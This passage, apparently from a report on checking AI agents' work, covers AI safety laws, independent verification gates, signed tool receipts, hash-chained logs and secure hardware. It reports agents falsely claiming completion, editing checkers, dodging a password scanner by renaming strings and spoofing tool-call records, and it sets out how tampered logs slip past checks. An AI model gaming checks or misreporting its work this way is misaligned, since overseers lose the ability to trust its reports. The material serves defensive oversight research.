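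These are allegations, and the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But a court, unlike a reader of a system card, can order a company to hand over internal records. The state says that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mainly with published material and redacted messages.

### What the law requires

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to verify what they say. SB 53 follows this approach, but so far it has done more to let companies design their own practices than to help government verify their claims.

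California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law addresses extreme risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require an outside audit.

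Incident reports also leave gaps. Even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it. But ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to compare a particular developer's incidents with its system cards.

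New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires faster incident reporting. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

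The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and report serious incidents. The regulator therefore sees more than the public does. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find anyone qualified.

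OpenAI's new framework covers both the California law and the European code, and its wording shows how much these rules leave to the company. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts and will assess the framework itself at least once a year.

An audit could show whether a company had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic, which wrote a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the SB 53 framework because it requires so little. She also cites the opposing view of policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of detailed rules may be a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to set good standards. Both can be right, since legislators might write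 poor technical rules and companies that write their own have a reason to make them easy to meet.

### How US defence contractors lost the right to vouch for themselves

The Pentagon has already relied on similar self-reporting for its suppliers' cybersecurity. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Pentagon mostly took their word that they had done so. From late 2020, contractors also had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database.

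A 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general had already found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones like strong passwords and a second login step.

The scores could also be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to the US Department of Justice, MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. One case can't establish how common such errors were, but this score stayed in the database for more than two years despite being 246 points too high.

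The Pentagon's replacement is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it first published in 2020 and began writing into contracts on November 10, 2025. The first phase relied mostly on self-assessment. In the second, scheduled for November 10, 2026, contracts involving more sensitive information generally require a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, renewed every three years. The rules will apply in full from November 2028. Even then, the Pentagon expects outside assessors to certify only about a third of the companies covered. Most of the others hold less sensitive information and will continue to assess themselves, with a senior company official personally affirming the result each year.

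MORSECORP's consultant could measure the error because both scores used the same 110 requirements, which the company had not written. AI developers have no such common list. If Illinois's auditors measure each developer against its own framework, they will be able to identify broken commitments, but a developer could avoid that finding by committing to less.

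## What makes a check independent of the agent it judges?

The simplest alternative to trusting the agent's report is for the harness to run the check itself. In the release example, the agent edits the code and says it has finished. The harness then runs the scanner and the tests on the files the company is about to publish, and the release goes out only if the scanner finds nothing and every test passes.

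A program that decides in this way is a gate, but being separate from the agent doesn't guarantee that it is independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues set three conditions: the gate and the agent must be distinct, the gate must not take the agent's transcript as input, and the agent must be unable to write to the gate's code. A validation step kept in the same code repository as the work usually meets only the first, because one set of edits can change both the product and the test for it, and the step often receives the agent's own summary of what it did.

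### From attempt to verdict

The harness that Bhardwaj and colleagues built runs each task as a loop:

1. The agent works on the files it is allowed to change.
2. The harness looks for changes to protected files, which include the gate's code and reference data. If it finds any, it stops the run.
3. The gate reads the work and returns one of three verdicts: pass, reject or unable to judge.
4. The harness records the verdict in a log outside the agent's workspace.
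5. After a pass, the harness marks the step done. After a rejection, the agent tries again until it reaches a limit on attempts or stops making progress. If the gate was unable to judge, the run ends with an error.

The gate should return the third verdict only when the gate itself is broken. For example, the scanner's list of password patterns may be missing, which the agent can't fix by trying again. If the release folder is empty, the gate should reject the work, because filling that folder was the agent's job.

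Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the loop with workers designed to cheat. One changed nothing but claimed to have finished, and the gate rejected its work. Others edited the checker or planted a settings file that changed which tests would run, and the harness stopped them before the gate ran. The loop also caught an honest mistake by a misconfigured commercial agent, which reported success without changing anything in the folder that the gate was reading. The gate rejected its work four times.

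They also proved that if the harness marks a step done, the log contains a pass for that step. The proof follows the procedure, which never uses the agent's claim. Only one line marks a step done, and it runs only after the step has passed and the harness has recorded the verdict.

The proof shows that the gate issued the verdict, but it would hold even if the gate passed everything. Whether the work deserved to pass depends on how good the gate is.

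### Gates that pass when nothing is there

The accounts checker that passed an empty ledger was independent of the agent in all three respects, yet an agent could pass on its first attempt by deleting all the ledger's rows. The task's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not enforce this rule. An instruction that appears only in the prompt depends on the agent to comply, which is what the gate is supposed to check.

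The citation checker that missed invented cases had the same problem, because it used one list of law reports both to find citations and to validate them.

Reviewers easily miss this kind of vacuity because every condition in the gate is correct, but a statement about "every transaction" is true when there are no transactions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 vacuous tests in their own test suite, including three security tests that still passed when the researchers stopped the software from registering any tools. One of the three required that no tool accept a file path.

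The repaired accounts checker requires every original transaction to be present, which also catches an agent that deletes only the problematic ones. A password gate could require every file on the company's release list, and could plant a dummy password in a copy of the release to confirm that the scanner finds it. Deciding what must be present takes judgement, since a gate that requires every old file will reject a release that correctly leaves one out.

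### Gates that ask the subject for the answer

A gate can also fail because it gets its answer from the thing it is checking. Two commercial AI agents found three such self-attested checks in the code of Bhardwaj and colleagues. Neither agent had written the software, and Bhardwaj and colleagues reproduced each fault by hand.

One check required every pass to come with an explanation. It tested whether the explanation was blank by calling a text-trimming routine that belonged to the explanation itself. A gate could therefore get a blank explanation past the check by supplying one whose routine returned "looks-fine".

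Another check tested an installer against a stand-in for the user's system. The stand-in accepted every installation, but many real systems refuse the kind the installer attempted. When Bhardwaj and colleagues rewrote the test, the old installer failed five of the new test's seven cases.

The third fault was in the log. The harness was supposed to record which gate had judged each attempt, but it relied on the gate to identify itself, and the gate could report a false identity. The log was tamper-evident, so it would reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written.

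The harness should use a value that the subject of the check can't control. Bhardwaj and colleagues made the harness apply its own trimming routine and record the gate's identity from the harness's own settings. A test stand-in must refuse whatever the real system refuses. In the release example, the harness should take the location of the release folder from the company's publishing settings, not from the agent's report.

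### How much broken work gets through

A gate's false-accept rate is the share of defective work that it passes. To measure it, Bhardwaj and colleagues broke work that their gates had accepted and ran the gates again. They decided in advance which edits counted as damage, so a gate's response could not affect the count.

The exercise found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. Bhardwaj and colleagues call all 47 vacuity, but their breakdown is more mixed. In 20 cases a gate accepted broken work, and in 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 the gate returned an "unable to judge" result when it should have rejected the work, and in two it rejected good work. So 34 of the defects let broken work through, and the total is a count of defects rather than separate gates.

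After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 broken pieces of work, so the false-accept rate is at most 1.8% with 95% confidence. Mechanical edits produced 171 of the 209, and five AI agents, which knew each task's purpose but had not seen its gate, wrote the other 38. Before the repairs, the agents had beaten a password scanner by renaming "password" to "passwd" and by splitting a password into two pieces that the program would later join.

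The zero was misleading because Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same edits to find the defects and to score the repaired gates. It showed only that those edits exposed no more defects. The mechanical edits were also very similar, since each emptied the file or replaced all its contents with blanks or filler.

They then froze the gates and tried edits that kept a file's structure but removed its substance, such as a contract with all its headings and no text beneath them. The gates seemed to accept 21 of 67 such files. On inspection, seven of these still met their requirements. For example, a test with all its code deleted satisfies a rule against fixed delays. Excluding those seven left 14 false accepts out of 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%.

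Three of the 14 came from gates that checked legal documents for required headings. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already repaired this fault in a similar gate for operating manuals, but not in the legal-document gates.

A company needs the false-accept rate for the faults its own agents produce in ordinary work, and the 23.3% doesn't measure that either. Combining the two sets gives 14 false accepts out of 269, or about 5%, but that figure depends on the mix of edits. The company can get a closer estimate by having someone who hasn't seen the gate keep inventing new kinds of fault.

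Even a low rate of false passes matters if the agent can retry. If a gate passes 2% of defective attempts and an agent makes ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This assumes that the gate's errors on different attempts are unrelated. An agent that learns from each rejection might have a higher chance of getting a defective attempt through.

### Rules about how the work is done

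Many safety rules concern the steps an agent takes, and the finished work may look the same whether or not the agent followed them. For instance, if a manager must approve a release before it goes out, a scan of the published files can't show that the manager did.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents reach the right result in the wrong way. They ran three models on tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test that Advani used, which scores tasks mainly by their outcome. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent in each run also followed company policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

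| Model | Retail: success | Retail: success with all six met | Airline: success | Airline: success with all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. In the retail tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi by outcome alone but below it once the requirements counted. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed 94–95% of the judge's verdicts. That check gives little information about violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 was also judging its own runs. The six requirements carry equal weight, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does.

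A gate can catch some of these violations before they do harm. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, placed a second model between the agent and any tool that makes a change, such as a booking or a refund. Before each of these calls, the second model reads the conversation and the company's policy, then either allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent a message listing what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation.

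The test used 50 airline tasks, with four trials of each. With a separate check, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT 5.4 instead reviewed its own pending calls, with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50%. This favours a separate check, although the difference between 50% and 58% is only four tasks.

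The verifier helped much less outside the airline tests, adding one fully successful task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom. Even in the airline tests, GPT 5.4 skipped a required step before 29% of the changes it made in tasks that called for a change, compared with 34% without the verifier. Sonnet's rate fell more, from 15% to 4%.

PolicyGuard has to break the rule that a gate should not read the agent's transcript. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from a simpler version of the verifier, the verifier could no longer check whether the customer had agreed, so the agent failed every run in which it should have made a change. But the agent doesn't control the whole transcript, since the harness supplies the tool results and customers write their own messages. A gate that checks procedure can rely on those parts and ignore the agent's assertions.

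PolicyGuard prompts its verifier to trust only values confirmed by tool results, but a model might not follow that instruction. Some rules are simple enough for a program to enforce. For example, a company could program its publishing tool to run only if the harness's log contains a completed scan of the exact version being published.

### A model as the gate

Many requirements are hard to reduce to a program, so developers may use a model as the gate. Giving that model a separate role and separate permissions does not make it a good judge. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the operating system to separate three agents: one could read the full requirements, one could edit the files, and one gave the final verdict.

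The verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that a scoring program failed. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Many runs ended without a verdict, and counting those as rejections lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the working agent's claim that it had finished. In those cases the check was still self-attested, even though the verifier was a separate agent that could not edit the work.

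A judge with little evidence can still be useful. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), each agent's own model reviewed the last eight messages of a retail task without access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). A correct run was about 2.1 times as likely to pass as a failed one, so a pass was only modest evidence that the work was right. The review also came at the end, when a rejection could not reverse a refund the agent had already made.

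Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model judge to a deterministic gate does not raise the false-accept rate, provided that the work must pass both. A deterministic gate is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same files. Anything that passes both checks has passed the gate, so even a bad judge can remove false accepts but not add them. Someone who hides text in a file to persuade the judge still has to get the work past the gate.

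The proof doesn't guarantee any improvement. Suppose a judge that approves 49% of broken work reviewed the 14 hollowed-out files that the frozen gates had accepted. If its errors were unrelated to the gates' errors, it would approve about seven of the files, and the false-accept rate would fall from 23% to about 12%. If the judge and the gates missed the same faults, all 14 would still pass.

Adding a judge may mean that more good work is rejected. The company loses the guarantee if it accepts work that passes only one of the two gates, a setup that Bhardwaj and colleagues' software won't run. It also loses the guarantee if it relaxes the deterministic gate because it now has a judge.

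Models may be more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent's finished work to a separate critic model, which could run its own checks but not edit anything. The agent then made repairs based on the critic's findings. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and added 13–25% to the cost. Simply rejecting the agent's first attempt and telling it to continue raised the rate by 2.1 to 6.0 points and added 60–76% to the cost.

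### When one model writes the work and the check

A gate can satisfy every rule about access and still contain the agent's mistakes. If a model misreads a requirement and writes both the product and its tests from that misreading, the harness will run the tests correctly and accurately record a pass, even though the product is faulty.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured part of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write solutions to programming tasks, then kept faulty solutions whose faults were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote after producing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code existed, so the order of the work matters. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Even the 25% rate is low, partly because the researchers had discarded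 the easiest faults.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, argues that a second review may add little because a reviewer without an outside statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, together they miss only 4% when their errors are unrelated, but the full 20% when they have the same blind spots.

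Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one model work in sequence. In 90% of the missions where either copy failed, both did. Using a different model weakened this link, but changing only the vendor did not. They have not yet tested whether a model's work gets past gates written by the same model more often than gates written by another.

Varying how a model writes the check may help a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn written requirements into formal specifications, precise statements that a computer can check. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same error in 25.2% of cases if the model wrote both in the same formal language, and in 21.9% if it wrote them in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

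Model-written checks can also be far too strict. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a model writes the checker for each task, accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions on Terminal-Bench. A company with a check that strict will want to loosen it, and may well give that job to the agent whose work keeps failing. The agent would then control the check on its own work. It is safer for a person or a different model to write the tests from the requirements before the agent starts, and for someone other than the agent to approve any later changes.

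## What does a signed record of an agent's actions prove?

A company that puts its password scan behind a gate may still have to show later that the scan ran. Suppose a customer finds an exposed password six months after a release and asks whether the company scanned that release. The company can produce the agent's report and a log file, but anyone with access to its servers could have written both after the customer asked.

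Cryptography can make a record of an agent's actions much harder to fake. What the record proves still depends on who signed it and whether anything is missing from it.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a secure method, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A company that keeps the hash of its release can therefore check later whether a copy is identical.

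A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that message, but not that the message is true.

A simpler method, HMAC, uses one secret key both to make a signature and to check it. It works well inside a company but can't convince an outsider, because anyone who can check a signature could also have forged it.

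A hash chain protects a whole log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 40, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

### A receipt for the password scan

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, applies these methods to AI agents. The model asks for a tool, and the harness runs it and writes a signed receipt. The harness then gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's ID, but never the signing key. A receipt for the password scan might look like this:

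| Field | Content for the scan |
|---|---|
| ID | A unique number, such as r-0187 |
| Tool name | password_scan |
| Input hash | Hash of the settings given to the scanner, such as the folder name |
| Output hash | Hash of everything the scanner printed |
| Result count | 0 findings |
| Facts | 60 files scanned, none skipped |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11, with a duration of 4.2 seconds |
| Signature | HMAC over the ID, tool name, both hashes and the time |

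When the agent reports "scan complete, no findings", a checking program looks for a receipt that supports the claim. If the agent never ran the scanner, the harness didn't write one. The agent can invent a receipt ID, but it won't match anything in the harness's store, and the agent has no key to sign a receipt itself. If the scan ran and found three passwords, the receipt's result count contradicts "no findings".

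Basu also asks the model to label each claim as tool output, inference or something else, and to cite the receipt behind it. Between 85% and 92% of answers included these labels, depending on the model, and the program treats the rest as unsupported.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both the count and the facts. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change three findings to zero without invalidating the signature. An auditor with the scanner's full output could catch the change by checking the output against its hash and recounting the findings, but signing every field would be simpler.

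### Planted errors and natural ones

Basu tested the method on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, each with a request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's answer. The answer was correct in 600 of them, and Basu inserted one of six kinds of error into each of the other 1,200.

The checker caught 94.2% of fabricated tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, and their separate rates average 87%.

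The inserted errors were also unusually easy to find by lookup. Basu fabricated a tool call by adding a reference to an ID that didn't exist, which is what the checker searches for. An OverclaimBench agent that claims to have read 240 proofs may cite no ID at all, and it has genuine receipts for the files it did open. One receipt might cover a command that printed parts of many files. To test such a claim, someone has to work out which files appeared in the output, as Smyth and colleagues did. If an agent doesn't mention the files it skipped, there is no false claim to look up.

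Testing with planted errors also can't measure how often each kind of error occurs in practice, so receipts could catch more or less than 94.2% of an agent's false reports.

A smaller test used errors that models made themselves. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, ran two models with tools that sometimes failed or crashed, then compared 60 of their replies with signed receipts. The checker caught 25 of the 26 replies that claimed something the receipts didn't support. But it flagged 13 of the 34 replies that made no unsupported claims (38%), so about a third of its warnings were false alarms.

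Seven of those 13 false alarms came from replies in which the agent said it had tried something and failed. Overseers especially need these admissions, and a system that rejects them gives the agent a reason to leave them out. The other six involved tool names the checker did not recognise. Maxwell expects better configuration to reduce both kinds of false alarm.

The cryptography worked when Maxwell tested it by altering 200 receipts, and the software rejected every one. The difficult step was deciding what a sentence in the report meant and which receipt would support it. A company could avoid much of this by having the harness fill in the factual parts of a report, such as the number of files scanned, directly from the receipts.

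### Who holds the signing key?

Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record as easily as a true one. Agents have already spoofed records of their own tool calls, as METR and Redwood Research found, so a log that an agent can write to is not evidence of what it did. Moving the key away from the agent removes some ways to cheat and leaves others:

| Who signs | What the signature prevents | What can still go wrong |
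|---|---|---|
| The agent | Others altering the record unnoticed | The agent signs for a scan that never ran |
| The harness | The agent inventing a call | Whoever controls the harness invents or omits one |
| A proxy run by the operator | The agent or its harness inventing a call | The operator signs a false record, or a call bypasses the proxy |
| The service that received the call | The agent or its operator inventing a call | The service lies, or the agent never calls it |

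Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that Basu's receipts offer no protection against a compromised operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, because the operator owns the harness that signs them. How much this matters depends on who is relying on the record. A company that runs its own agent and wants to know whether the scan happened has little reason to deceive itself. But if a contractor runs the agent, the client's evidence that the work was done is signed by the contractor's own harness.

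In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a harness's own seal guarantees little. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the record after aider wrote it.

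In a review of 16 agent frameworks, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An AI model made these judgments by reading the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16.

A proxy is a separate program that passes tool calls between the agent and its tools. Maxwell's proxy keeps the signing key out of the agent's process and away from the tools it starts. This protection works only if the agent has no way around the proxy, and coding agents usually have one because they can access a command line directly. Maxwell also notes that if a tool falsely returns "success", the proxy will record and sign that false result.

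*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, starts from the problem that an operator can silently alter or omit log entries. But according to Figuera, the draft's own software signs on behalf of whoever operates the proxy. The signatures make later alterations detectable, but the operator can still sign a false entry or leave one out.

A second signature helps only if its signer has independent knowledge. The IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), another draft, lets the caller and the agent sign the same record. It warns that two valid signatures do not show that the work was correct, that either party observed every detail, or that the two did not collude.

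### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera's solution is to have the service that receives a call sign for it. Suppose the agent uploads the finished release to a public software registry. Under Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the record would form as follows:

1. The agent presents a token that authorises the upload. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the software company.
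2. The registry accepts or refuses the upload and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with the registry's own key.
4. It sends the receipt to a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed. Independent witnesses countersign the log's state, which stops its operator from quietly rewriting it.
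5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent can't substitute a different encryption key, because whoever issued the token also signed it. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge the registry's signature. In Figuera's measurements, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to a public log, and each receipt was under half a kilobyte.

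Figuera acknowledges the protocol's limits. An agent that never calls a service produces no receipt, so an empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or did something elsewhere. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. The log may also withhold entries. If it returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten will pass every check, and the owner won't know about the rest.

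The biggest practical problem is that services have no reason to take part, and Figuera reported in 2026 that none did. Regulators could require receipts, or payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them, but neither change is within an individual company's control.

Sello could document the upload, but a password scanner often runs on the same machine as the agent, so no outside service receives the call. Sello could document the scan only if the company sent its files to an outside scanning service, which might be reasonable for a public release but unacceptable for confidential code.

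### Two weak points in a hash chain

Bhardwaj and colleagues store their gates' verdicts in a hash-chained log and describe two ways to defeat it. The simpler is to edit the last entry, which leaves the chain consistent because no later entry contains its hash. The last entry also holds the run's final verdict, so it is the obvious one to change to make a failed run look like a pass.

The other attack is to rewrite the whole file. Calculating the hashes requires no secret key, so an attacker can change any entry and then recalculate every hash after it. Signing each entry would stop an outsider from doing this, but not the person who holds the signing key.

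Both attacks fail if someone else already has a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the company sends that hash to its customer on the day of the release. If an employee later changes "reject" to "pass", the log will end in a different hash from the one the customer holds. The customer doesn't need to see the log until there is a dispute, but must receive the hash before anyone alters the file.

The protection depends on how reliably the hash is witnessed. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a hash displayed on the operator's own screen weak evidence. A copy in an append-only build log is better, and a copy countersigned by a service that the run can't reach is better still.

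An attacker can also cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The saved hash would expose this too, and so would a separate list of the steps the run should contain, provided the attacker can't edit that list.

Hash chains make it harder to remove private information. The log entries include file paths and some of the gate's output, and a password scanner's output may contain the passwords it found. The company has to remove any passwords before it writes the entry, because deleting them later would break the chain and look like tampering. For the same reason, it can delete old records only one whole run at a time.

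Replacing the password with its hash may not hide it, since someone can hash millions of likely passwords until one matches. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), a design for signed records of AI experiments, avoids this problem by mixing private values with a secret random number before hashing them.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Signatures and hash chains protect a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its contents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes integrity from completeness, meaning that the record contains everything that happened. A signature cannot prove completeness because it cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

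Dai and colleagues found such gaps without trying to create them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects them and prompts the model again, but doesn't save the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote of three, noticed 37%.

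A second record worked much better. A program outside the harness logged the harness's traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own record, looking for events missing from the record and entries with no matching event. In a test on 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered records, although it did find tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.

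It was harder to get a false entry past the ledger than past a reader, but still possible. Dai and colleagues gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries. It made 100 attempts in two rounds of 50. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record got past the original rules. A stricter rule, which counts each genuine sentence only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

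Logging processes as well as the conversation proved important. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The model repeated the false result it had been shown, and nothing in the conversation log contradicted it. But the separate process log had the test program's exit code, a number showing whether it had succeeded, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness had changed one. The same kind of log could show that a password scanner had started and how it had exited, but not everything it had printed.

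An operator who controls both records could still falsify them together. The model's provider may be able to act as a witness, because it stores its own copy of each model call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls and found that all matched the ledger.

Zhao uses an invented case to show how separate records can settle a claim. A firm with an email agent states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March under a particular policy, then identifies three records: the agent's log, an authorization server's log of approvals and a mail gateway's log of deliveries.

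For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorization server recorded no approval, so the claim is false. For a third, part of the server's log is missing, and nobody can tell whether a person approved the email. Even if every email in the agent's log had an approval, the firm would still need the gateway's record to show that the agent had sent no others.

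Another way to expose missing entries is to state in advance what the record must contain. Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 simulated sales between AI agents before running any of them. When they withheld one final receipt, their verifier returned "inconclusive" instead of passing the experiment. The software company could set the list of 60 files before the agent starts and require a scan result for each one.

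Zhu and Chang also compared their design with a generic signed receipt, which lacked the information needed to settle any of 12 claims about their experiments, such as whether two groups had followed the same rules. Their own receipts settled all 12, though Zhu and Chang had designed the format for those claims. A company should therefore decide which claims it wants to prove before choosing what to record.

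### How the password scan fares

A receipt signed by someone other than the agent is good evidence that the scanner ran, but it doesn't necessarily identify which version of the code was scanned. Basu's input hash covers the settings given to the tool, so a scan of a folder called "release" has the same input hash whatever the folder contains. If the agent changed the code after the scan, the old receipt would still look right. The harness could prevent this by adding a hash of the files to the receipt, which the company could compare with the version it publishes.

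If the scanner lists every file it read, an auditor can compare the signed list with the release to see whether any files were missed. If it prints only "scan complete", the signature protects only that message, which doesn't show which files were read.

A valid receipt can also record a misleading result. In the Biome case, a receipt would have preserved the agent's filtered summary, which omitted errors. An auditor would need the original command to notice the filter, because a receipt that stores only the command's hash doesn't show what the agent ran.

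A scanner with no password patterns would produce an equally valid receipt showing zero findings, so the company still has to establish that the check is adequate. Similarly, in Basu's results, 1.3% of the answers that the system marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data.

Finally, the scan's receipt doesn't cover anything that happened after the scan. If the scanner found a password, the company would need further records to show that someone removed it, scanned the corrected version and published that same version.

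### What vendors sign today

Some AI companies already sign parts of their models' output, but not in a form that would prove the password scan took place. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared four vendors:

| Vendor | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocks of the model's reasoning |
| Google | The model's reasoning and its requests to call tools |
| OpenAI | No tool calls, although it can enforce their format |
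| Amazon Bedrock | No individual tool calls, although it keeps audit logs |

Anthropic's and Google's signatures let each company confirm that text sent back to its model originally came from that model. Ansari notes that outsiders cannot use them to verify where a tool call came from. Google's signature covers only the request to call the tool, so it would still be valid if the scanner never started.

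Amazon, Google and OpenAI have also offered services that test models and report the results. According to Ansari, none of the three signs those results, so a customer or regulator who receives a report can't use a signature to check whether anyone altered it.

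## What can secure hardware and cryptographic proofs add?

Suppose a contractor builds the release for a client, runs the password scan on its own servers and signs the receipt itself. The client can't install a gate on those servers, and the contractor may not want to hand over its code before the client pays. Outside evaluators of commercial AI models are in a similar position, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the developer won't share the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model.

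Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs both let an outsider check a computation run on a machine someone else controls. Secure hardware now adds only a few per cent overhead to running a model. Cryptographic proofs require trusting fewer people, but producing one takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model.

### How remote attestation works

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which shields it from the rest of the machine and from the owner's administrators. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the processor, identifying the program in the enclave. It is nearly the opposite of a self-attested check, because the processor measures the program and the program can't control what is reported.

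Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give a detailed account of the process. For the password scan, it would work like this:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor during manufacture. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The contractor starts an enclave that contains the scanner. Each layer of software, from the firmware upwards, hashes the next layer before starting it. These hashes are the measurement.
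3. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown.
4. The client sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
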